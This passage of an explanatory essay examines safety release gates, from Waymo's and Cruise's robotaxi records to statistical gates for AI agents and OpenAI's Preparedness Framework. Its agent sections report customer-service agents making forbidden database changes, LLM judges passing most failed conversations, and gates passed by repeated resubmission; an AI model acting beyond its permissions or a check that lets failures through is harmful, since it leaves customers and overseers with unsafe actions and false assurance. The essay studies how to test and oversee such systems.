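Waymo also checked whether its scenarios resembled real traffic. During road tests, safety drivers sometimes took control, and engineers then simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had created the danger. The test library had no equivalent for 106 of these, or 25 percent. Of those 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. But even a library of that size had missed a quarter of these collisions, so passing its tests was limited evidence of how the system would handle situations nobody had listed. Waymo relies on its other criteria to find those situations.

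### UL 4600 asks for an argument

UL 4600 is a safety standard for self-driving vehicles written by Underwriters Laboratories, a standards organisation, and the company Edge Case Research. It calls for a safety case from the developer, and its definition of a safety case is almost identical to the Ministry of Defence definition that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace after the Nimrod accident. Webb, Smith and colleagues emphasise that the standard doesn't prescribe any overall design process or safety method. It also sets no pass mark, since it defines a result as "acceptable" if it achieves the level of risk determined in the safety case itself, a definition Favarò and colleagues quote in their 2023 paper.

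A pass mark is an alternative to a safety case. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a procedure in which testers choose a sample of scenarios and score the car's behaviour. A car that breaks a prescriptive rule fails immediately. If it breaks none, the testers weigh the likelihood and severity of its other failures. Anyone with the results can check the verdict, but it covers only the sampled scenarios. A safety case can cover the whole service, including remote staff and maintenance, but someone has to judge whether its argument is sound and whether the developer set a strict enough limit on risk.

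Waymo's safety case is mainly an argument that its release process can be trusted to determine whether each software version is safe, whereas the hospital's safety case in the earlier example was an argument that one trial was safe. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the safety case as documenting and "pressure-testing" that process. Focusing on the process makes sense for a company that changes its software repeatedly, since it doesn't have to write a new argument for each version. But if the process can't detect a certain kind of problem, it will miss that problem in every release.

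Waymo has taken some precautions against bias in its safety case. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the tests write it, and another internal reviewer checks their work. But all of them answer to the company whose product they are assessing. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval would have less to lose from a delay, although QinetiQ's failure on the Nimrod showed that an outside reviewer can be useless.

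### What happened on the road

Waymo's cars have so far crashed much less often than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Human Progress, a website that reported the results, the rate of intersection crashes with reported injuries was 96 percent lower than for human drivers. The rate was 92 percent lower for crashes involving pedestrians and 82 percent lower for those involving cyclists.

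By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million driverless miles, the sum of the city figures on its safety data page. The company calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes the estimate is uncertain, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 85 to 99 percent.

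The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, July 2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and period. Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes while driverless, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Based on the number of crashes, a rough uncertainty interval for that reduction is 59 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent.

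These intervals account only for chance and would not correct an unfair comparison. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested the difference might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. Companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, according to TechSpot, so outside researchers depend on Waymo's voluntary disclosure of its mileage.

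Streetsblog USA also objected that human drivers are far too low a standard. That is a good reason to raise the target over time but a poor reason to keep these cars off the road now, because if the reductions are even roughly right, the passengers would otherwise be travelling in more dangerous cars. The results are also some evidence that Waymo's gate works, although they don't separate the effect of the reviews from that of good engineering.

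### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after an incident in Georgia. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases since the start of the school year, according to The Robot Report. In one, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it.

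Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said the cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. The district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had told it about the fix, as described in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. More incidents followed on 12 and 14 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules, also began its own inquiry.

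Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Crash statistics couldn't reveal the problem because they don't count illegal passes that end without a collision. Waymo makes much the same point in its papers, where it insists on judging individual events as well as overall rates.

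The criterion on rules of the road should have caught the fault, because it requires test scenarios for the applicable traffic laws and target rates for those Waymo prioritises. Either the scenarios missed this behaviour or the reviewers accepted it, and Waymo hasn't published enough to show which. The November update is more worrying than the original fault. Waymo's rules require a readiness review for software upgrades, so if the company followed them, its reviewers had just examined this problem when they approved a fix that proved incomplete.

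The incident on 12 January had a different cause. EVMagz, citing the NTSB, reported that the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan for help and the assistant answered "No" to its prompt. The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributed the violation to this mistake. But in 2020 Webb, Smith and colleagues had written that the car did not need remote assistance for anything "safety-critical". Stopping for children is safety-critical, so either that statement was no longer true or the software had failed to treat the bus as a safety matter, and retraining the assistant would not fix either problem.

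In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a safety engineer who has long written about self-driving cars, concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem. He expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB still lists the cause as under investigation. One of Waymo's own criteria provides for suspending part of the service when a new danger appears, and the school district had asked it to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Pausing at those times until someone had shown that the fix worked would have been a modest precaution.

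### Cruise and the missing explanation

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi, which Cruise later said had misread the collision as a side impact, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Self Drive News attributed the suspension to Cruise's failure to disclose details of the incident in its first meetings with regulators.

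Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong in those meetings. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. They found that Cruise had intended to show regulators the full video. In some meetings a poor connection prevented this, and the company sent the video only in the following weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that even when the whole video played, Cruise staff did not say that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself".

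Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that, according to people familiar with the video, the dragging was easy to miss. The regulators could therefore have watched the whole video without learning the most important fact about the collision. The lawyers concluded that Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" showed a basic misunderstanding of what regulators needed to know, and they criticised its leaders for an us-versus-them mentality.

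The headline of SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) gives the finding most favourable to Cruise. Cruise chose and paid the investigators, so the finding deserves some caution, but their criticism was harsh enough to suggest that they weren't simply protecting a client. The finding also matters less than it seems to, because a regulator that doesn't know about the dragging can't act on it, whether the company hid it or merely hoped someone would notice.

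### What the permit had tested

A robotaxi company in California needs approval from two state agencies. The DMV approves the vehicle and the area and conditions in which it may drive, and the company then applies to the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. In a recent application, Waymo attached the DMV's approval letter of 21 November 2025 and a map of the approved area. A permit like this specifies where a vehicle may operate, but it doesn't show how the car will behave in each rare emergency. The state would have to do far more testing of its own to find that out beforehand.

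The Cruise car's failure would have been hard to catch even with a good test. The other driver caused the collision, and Cruise called its car's initial impact unavoidable, so the car might have passed a comparison with an attentive human driver. Its own error was to move afterwards with a person beneath it. Waymo's collision avoidance tests, as Kusano and colleagues describe them, count contacts and estimate injuries from the impact, so they would not have measured the dragging. A gate needs a separate criterion for what the car does after a collision, starting with whether it checks for anyone underneath before moving.

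The state can't test for everything, so its permits depend on what companies report once the cars are in service. Suspending a permit for poor disclosure is reasonable even if the car's overall crash record is good, because the regulator can no longer rely on the evidence behind its approval. Reporting rules should therefore leave less to a company's discretion. After any collision with an injury, a regulator could require the complete video within a day and a written account of every movement the car made before and after the impact.

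## Automated release gates for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools. An airline's agent, for example, can look up a booking, cancel it and refund the customer. Its behaviour can shift when the airline edits its instructions or when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Waymo's executives can meet to discuss each major release of their driving software, but a company that runs an AI agent may change it several times a day, which is too often to hold a meeting each time. Several papers from 2026 propose gates that a program applies by itself, using a written rule to turn test results into a verdict.

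An automated gate applies its rule the same way regardless of the hour or the customer's importance. Thiokol's managers failed to do this on the evening before the Challenger launch. But the gate can't detect that too few tests were run or that they were graded incorrectly. The papers report far more progress on the first problem than on the second.

### How often an unfit agent passes

Suppose the airline wants an agent that handles at least 95 percent of requests correctly. It tests each version on 100 requests and passes any version that makes five mistakes or fewer. A version with a true success rate of 92 percent makes eight mistakes on average, but it can still pass by chance. The probability that it makes exactly k mistakes is C(100, k) × 0.08^k × 0.92^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. Summing this for k from 0 to 5 gives 0.18, so the airline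 would release this unfit agent about 18 percent of the time. It would also reject a good agent, with a true success rate of 97 percent, about 8 percent of the time.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) compares the cut-off with a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that the results leave plausible. An agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the cut-off and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In the paper's example, the cut-off is 85 percent and an agent succeeds in 90 percent of its trials. The result is inconclusive after 50 trials and after 100, but after 200 the bottom of the interval is just above 85 percent and the agent passes.

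This rule is much stricter than a simple cut-off. With 100 tests and a cut-off of 95 percent, the airline's agent would pass only if it made no mistakes, and the 92 percent version would do that about once in 4,000 attempts. But an excellent agent with a true success rate of 98 percent would pass only 13 percent of the time. Nearly all its other results would be inconclusive, and the airline would have to pay for more tests.

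Rare failures are the most expensive to rule out. If an agent's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 requests, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is 0.999^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower, this chance must be at most 5 percent. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 is 2,994.2, the airline needs 2,995 trials, all successful. An agent that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the allowed rate, would pass this test only 22 percent of the time. Bhardwaj puts the cost of one complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the test would cost between about $15,000 and $45,000.

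Preventing an agent from making the worst errors usually takes less work than measuring how often it makes them. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends enforcing permissions outside the model. In his example, an agent that screens product reviews can publish a review or pass it to a person, but a separate gateway stops it from changing the text. The gateway still needs testing, but the team doesn't need thousands of trials to estimate how often the agent would change a review.

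Repeated attempts undo much of this protection. If an unfit agent has a 5 percent chance of passing each independent attempt, the chance that it passes at least one of five is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent. For the 92 percent agent under the airline's simple cut-off, the chance is 63 percent. Drug companies are also tempted to repeat trials, but a trial takes years, while an agent's developers can resubmit within hours. Even developers who don't intend to cheat can raise their chances by making a small, useless edit after each failure and trying again. To keep the total risk of passing an unfit agent at 5 percent over five attempts, the airline would have to count the attempts and allow a risk of only about 1 percent on each.

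### Wald's test: accept, reject or continue

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful when an agent is obviously good or bad. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the sequential probability ratio test, in which testers check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough to decide.

The airline first chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 1 percent, and an unacceptable one, say 5 percent. It then tracks a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, because a success has a probability of 0.95 under the unacceptable rate and 0.99 under the acceptable one. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

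The airline also needs to know when to stop testing. Suppose it rejects an agent once the ratio reaches some number B. Every series of results that ends in rejection is then at least B times as likely to come from a bad agent as from a good one, so a bad agent's total chance of rejection is at least B times a good agent's. If the airline wants to reject 95 percent of bad agents and only 5 percent of good ones, it can set B at 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same reasoning gives 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, as the ratio at which to accept. These limits keep both error rates at about 5 percent.

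The sums are easier with logarithms. Each success subtracts 0.0412 from the running total and each failure adds 1.609, so one failure cancels out about 39 successes. The limits are −2.944 and +2.944. Since 2.944 ÷ 0.0412 = 71.4, the airline accepts an agent after 72 straight successes.

| Failures so far | Accept once successes reach | Reject if successes at the latest failure were at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
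| 0 | 72 | Not possible |
| 1 | 111 | Not possible |
| 2 | 150 | 6 |
| 3 | 189 | 45 |

In all other cases, the verdict is to continue. For example, an agent with one failure and 80 successes has not done well enough to be accepted or badly enough to be rejected.

Wald's approximate formulas for sequential testing give an average of 107 trials for an agent that fails 1 percent of the time and 64 for one that fails 5 percent. A test with a fixed number of trials and error rates no higher than 5 percent would need 181. Bhardwaj, who adapts sequential testing for agents, reports that it cut the number of trials by 78 percent in his experiments. In his worked example, he gives 34 trials as the average for rejecting an agent whose success rate has fallen from 90 to 80 percent, but his own formula gives more than 50.

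The error rates hold only at the two failure rates the airline chose. An agent that fails 2.5 percent of the time is about equally likely to be accepted or rejected, and it needs more trials on average than a good or a bad one. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If an agent answers the same easy question correctly 72 times, the airline learns very little about the other questions.

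Bhardwaj recommends a maximum of 30 trials per scenario for routine releases. With the airline's limits, that can be enough to reject an agent but is never enough to accept one. A gate that caps the number of trials therefore needs a rule for what happens when they run out without a decision, and the result must not be a PASS.

### Why a changed agent starts again

When the verdict is to continue, further results are added to the running total. Wald's limits account for checking after every trial, so continuing doesn't give the agent an extra chance to pass by luck. After a REVISE, the ratio must restart at 1 because, as with the hospital's software, old results don't count for a changed version.

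Developers will be tempted to keep the old results after changing an agent, especially when the change is small. Suppose a gate requires 72 straight successes, and developers edit the agent's instructions after 40. If they count those 40 towards the new version, it needs only 32 more. If the edit has raised the failure rate to 5 percent, the new version has a 19 percent chance of passing, compared with 2.5 percent if it had to start again.

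Bhardwaj proposes a "warm start", which begins a test from earlier results. He warns that the test's error rates hold only if those results came from the same version of the agent or one with nearly the same success rate. But the gate is supposed to find out whether an edit to the agent changed its success rate. Recorded runs of the old version are still useful as a baseline, but testers have to run the new version too.

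Changing an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and safeguards can greatly change how often it fails, even when the model stays the same. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, ran the same models with a weak set of these and a thorough one. A mid-sized model failed 49.8 percent of deliberately difficult test turns with the weak set and 0.5 percent with the thorough one.

Comparing each version only with the last one is also risky. Under Bhardwaj's rule for detecting a decline, a drop counts as a failure only if it is statistically significant and at least a chosen size, such as 10 points. With that threshold, an agent could lose 8 points at each of three releases, falling from 95 to 71 percent, without failing the rule. NASA made this mistake with the O-rings when it compared new damage with the damage it had last accepted. A gate also needs a fixed minimum, such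 as the absolute cut-off in Bhardwaj's other rule.

### Five decision rules

The proposals also differ in the verdicts they allow and how they reach them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) generates test scenarios from an industry's regulations and issues a certificate for one version of an agent. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) assesses systems that answer questions using passages retrieved from a company's documents. Those systems are simpler than agents because they don't take actions, but the company faces the same decision about whether to release a new version.

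| Proposal | Verdicts | What decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bhardwaj | Deploy, block, manual review | Statistical verdicts on every scenario, and how much of the agent's behaviour the tests covered |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Approved, conditional, rejected | Results in scenarios built from regulations, business measures and attacks |
| Bousetouane | Ready, ready with caveats, not ready, blocked | A combined score out of 100, with cut-offs at 65 and 85, and hard blocks |
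| Zeloni and colleagues | Promote, manual review, block, not evaluable | Checks on each test case, and the probability that the new version is worse |
| Song | Release or block | Success in every repeated trial for safety rules, and at least 95 percent for quality rules |

Zeloni and colleagues adopt the most useful idea in these papers, which is that missing evidence can never lead to "promote". If a test produced no results, the case is "not evaluable", and if the scoring software returned nonsense, the case goes to a person. The rule matters because programs often average whatever scores they have, which leaves out any test that crashed.

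Song counts an indeterminate result as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules he leaves it out of the calculation and reports it separately. If an agent meets a quality rule in 80 of 100 trials, fails in 4 and gets no clear result in 16, its score is 80 out of 84, or 95.2 percent. It passes the 95 percent target even though all 16 unclear trials could have been failures.

His safety rule is also weaker than "100 percent" suggests, because success in every trial is weak evidence when there are few trials. An agent that breaks a rule once in 20 attempts has a 77 percent chance of completing five trials without breaking it.

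Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person, arguing that teams may reasonably accept some of them. That is sensible if the reviewer can examine evidence the program couldn't use, such as records of the failed trials. A reviewer who sees only the same inconclusive score has no more information than the program had. Even the stricter rule from Zeloni and colleagues catches missing evidence only if someone has listed that evidence as necessary. The readiness file for Challenger looked complete because nobody had required it to include O-ring data.

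Bousetouane tries to stop strong scores from hiding weak ones. He scores an agent on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with regulations, and the organisation's control over it. He then combines the four scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root, so a low score pulls the result down further than it would in an ordinary average.

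The hospital software in the earlier example scored 9 on four measures and 2 on recognising emergencies, an ordinary average of 7.6. Its geometric mean is 6.7, below the pass mark of 7. But if its developers raised the other four scores to 10, the geometric mean would be 7.2, and the software would pass without getting any better at recognising emergencies. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks, which cap an agent's score at one point below the lower cut-off.

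Middle verdicts such as conditional approval deserve more attention than they get. Suppose a gate approves agents that pass at least 95 of 100 tests, rejects those that pass fewer than 80, and conditionally approves the rest. An agent with a true success rate of 92 percent would get full approval about 18 percent of the time and conditional approval almost all the rest of the time. For most agents that are nearly good enough, the conditions would therefore matter more than the exact cut-offs. In Bousetouane's study, two of the three agents rated "ready with caveats" failed a later test.

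### Do the verdicts predict anything?

A gate is useful if the agents it passes fail less often than the ones it stops. Bousetouane tested this, but he has an interest in the result because he works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software that computes his index. He built 12 agents by combining two industries, three models, and two sets of instructions, one weak and one thorough. Each agent was scored on 25 test turns and then took an exam of 10 different turns. Eight of the agents failed the exam.

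He reports an AUC of 0.98, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing agent scored lower than a randomly chosen passing one, counting ties as half. Eight failures and four passes make 32 pairs, and the index ranked 31 correctly and tied on one.

The individual scores make this result less impressive. On behaviour alone, the best failing agent scored 52 and the worst passing agent scored 96. That is perfect separation, with an AUC of 1, but Bousetouane lists it as 0.80. He also reports that adding the hard-block cap improved the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but the cap changed none of the 12 scores, so it couldn't have changed the AUC.

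On these 12 agents, the behaviour score predicted the exam results better than the full index did, so his data don't support his argument that good behaviour in tests isn't enough. The argument may still be right, because tests can't show whether anyone is responsible for switching the agent off.

Zeloni and colleagues' statistical rule estimates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one by more than 3 percentage points. In the stricter of two settings, it blocks the version if the probability is at least 80 percent and sends it to a person if the probability is at least 40 percent but below 80. The researchers simulated the rule on versions that were 5 points worse, the same, or 5 points better, with between 20 and 200 test cases. All six researchers work for Protom Group, and an IT consulting firm uses the gate in its work for clients, so they have an interest in the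 results.

The stricter setting still promoted 22 to 35 percent of the worse versions, depending on the number of cases, compared with 29 to 42 percent for a naive rule that only compared the two observed success rates. But the stricter setting also held back 24 to 49 percent of the versions that hadn't changed. The default setting promoted 30 to 44 percent of the worse versions, which was sometimes no better than the naive rule.

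The researchers deserve credit for publishing these numbers, but the main problem is that there were too few tests. The old version's average success rate in the simulation was 86.5 percent. By Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a 5-point drop from that rate nine times out of ten takes about 920 tests of each version. No rule can get that much information from 200 cases scored only as pass or fail.

In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, Tuan and Sanyal's method for generating test scenarios covered 48.3 percent of the relevant regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for scenarios based on invented customers. Its advantage over asking a model to write scenarios was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Even with their method, an agent could have passed every scenario without being tested on about half of the requirements.

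They also describe a Vietnamese bank that ran an agent to screen new customers without letting its decisions take effect. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and the simulation gate then exposed the fault. A general test might never include a check for this kind of error, but a single case can't show how often the gate finds such errors.

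Bhardwaj and Song describe themselves as independent researchers. Bhardwaj's main results, from 7,605 trials that cost $227, measure how cheaply his methods detect changes in an agent. Song says that neither of his case studies is a controlled experiment. None of the five papers draws its main results from tracking released agents and counting their failures, which is what Waymo and the insurers did with cars.

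### The tau2-bench experiment

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested gates that check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. Release gates judge a whole version, but both kinds depend on telling good actions from bad ones. Im used tau2-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database. Each industry has a written policy, and in many tasks the right answer is to refuse, such as when a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel.

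He ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks three times with each of two models under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

| Condition | What happens when a checker objects to a change |
| --- | --- |
| No gate | There is no checker |
| Checking only | The software records the objection, and the change goes ahead |
| Checking and correction | The agent may try again twice, and then its last attempt goes ahead |
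| Checking, correction and termination | The agent may try again twice, and then the software blocks the change and ends the conversation |

Only the last condition has a real gate, because in the other two the change eventually goes ahead regardless of the checker's result. Im's statistical tests compare the last condition with no gate.

Agents without a gate made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations, or 11.1 percent. Nearly all of these were in the airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in retail. Im paired the conversations and found 21 pairs in which only the agent without a gate made a forbidden change and 15 in which only the agent with the full gate did. The total therefore fell from 60 to 54 with the full gate, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and in the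 airline tasks with the smaller model, the split was 11 to 4 in the gate's favor.

In retail, the gate seems to have done some harm. With the larger model, the agent wrongly acted or refused in 17 conversations that it had handled correctly without the gate, while the reverse happened in only 4. This difference was also no longer statistically significant after Im corrected for eight comparisons, but he found a plausible cause in the records. To save space, the checker received only the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages, or only the last eight messages if the result was still too long.

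In one conversation, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order. The order's status, which showed the change was allowed, began at character 950 of a message, so it never reached the checker. The checker objected five times, and the software ended the conversation. In another, the customer had proved her identity early on, but those messages were no longer in the checker's input, and the agent eventually gave up on a valid cancellation. Long messages were about twice as common in the retail tasks as in the airline tasks. Im didn't measure how much of the harm this fault caused, and he reported the results without fixing the checker and rerunning the experiment.

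The checker stopped legitimate changes because it lacked evidence. It must also have approved the roughly 54 forbidden ones, since the software blocked anything the checker still objected to after two corrections. The two models used as agents date from April 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The problem with the cut-off messages applies more generally. A checker that assumes something is absent because it can't see it is treating missing evidence as a failed check, and its objections then lead the agent to change something that was correct.

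### When the marker is wrong

Im also scored every conversation in several ways. The benchmark's own method compares the final database with the correct one. A company with real customers has no correct answers to compare against, so it usually has another language model, called an LLM judge, read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Im's judge gave the same answer 98.2 percent of the time when it read a conversation twice. But it agreed with the benchmark only 56.2 percent of the time, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

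By Im's figures, the judge passed 2,065 of the 2,160 conversations (95.6 percent), while the benchmark passed 53.4 percent. To find out which was more accurate, Im and a colleague read and labeled 120 conversations. Their labels imply that the agents handled about 57 percent of all requests correctly. A release gate that used this judge and required a 95 percent pass rate would have approved agents that mishandled an estimated 43 percent of requests.

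Better statistics can't correct for the failures the judge misses. If an agent fails 5 percent of the time and the judge misses 92 percent of its failures, as it did here, the agent appears to fail only 0.4 percent of the time. Wald's test, with the limits the airline chose, would almost certainly accept the agent, and running more trials would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

A stronger judge helped somewhat. The two readers had found 11 conversations with forbidden changes, and the original judge passed all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, passed six. When Im also gave it the written policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A gate with that judge would block nearly every agent, and its users would soon bypass it.

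Im's alternative is a simple check that uses no model and compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 fully correct conversations. These results make the check look better than it is, because it was told whether each task called for a change, and the readers defined a forbidden change partly as one the task didn't call for. It also can't tell whether the agent made the correct change. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the readers found something wrong with the decision to change the database, while the benchmark's full comparison caught 40. Still, a company can often say in advance which kinds of request should never lead to a change, and checking that takes almost no effort.

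It was harder to judge whether the agent followed the policy. Even after a meeting to agree on what the question meant, the two readers gave the same answer in only 74 percent of cases. None of Im's automatic methods did better than answering "yes" every time. A gate shouldn't depend on an automatic score for a question that two careful people often answer differently, at least until someone has broken the policy into rules that are easier to check.

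Zeloni and colleagues have a sound procedure for questions that people can answer. Before an LLM judge may block a release, at least two people label 100 or more examples from the company's own field, and the judge must agree with them closely enough. The company must repeat this whenever it changes the judge's model, instructions or cut-off. The researchers' tests on public data show why these checks are needed. A cheap judge always returned correctly formatted scores with plausible explanations, but it could barely tell supported answers from unsupported ones. A better judge did well on web search questions but much worse on legal contracts.

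## OpenAI's release reviews, from GPT-4o to the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

An airline can check its agent's work against a list of bookings. The company that built the underlying model faces harder questions, such as whether strangers could use the model to attack a power grid, which no program can answer by counting correct responses. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has people answer these questions under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available, with restrictions. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

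### Two thresholds and two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause harm on that scale and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without people |
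| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | It fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

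At High, a model makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, a model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is a threat on the company's own computers. At each Critical threshold, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard. It had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

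The review starts with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. Staff compare the scores with levels set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. OpenAI treats even the best test result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

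If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can respond in three ways.

| Response of the Safety Advisory Group | Nearest verdict |
| --- | --- |
| It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient and recommends release | PASS |
| It asks for more evaluation of the safeguards | Inconclusive |
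| It finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends stronger ones or a narrower release | REVISE, or PASS with conditions |

This is clearer than the FDA's complete response letter, which covers both missing evidence and a drug that needs changing. But the list has no STOP, so if the group thinks no safeguard would be enough, it can only keep recommending more safeguards. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. That makes sense for a small fault, but it discourages the group from recommending against a release.

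### A rule that outsiders could check

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had a firmer criterion. It graded models from low to critical, and OpenAI could release only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI later decided that rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed way to measure safeguards. That was reasonable, because a model that refuses every test question scores low even if a determined user could get around the refusals in an hour.

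The replacement depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI does not say how much assurance it needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is largely right, because the framework sets no numerical threshold, and two careful people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the risk is small enough.

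OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025, which means that persuasion capabilities can't block a release under the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and called for society-wide responses. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category.

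OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, partly brought persuasion back by covering harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The framework also covers loss of control over a model and counts much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI must add further safeguards before deploying the model. OpenAI still judges what is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the document.

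### The chief executive decides

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without the group.

The person who sets the company's commercial targets therefore also decides whether to release a model and manages the advisers. Waymo at least gives its decision to a board of several executives. At OpenAI, a chief executive who wants to release a model can overrule the advisers without breaking any rule, much as Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint before Challenger.

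OpenAI's board of directors is the main check on release decisions. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee to oversee major releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before release, and withdrawing a model from customers is much harder than withholding it.

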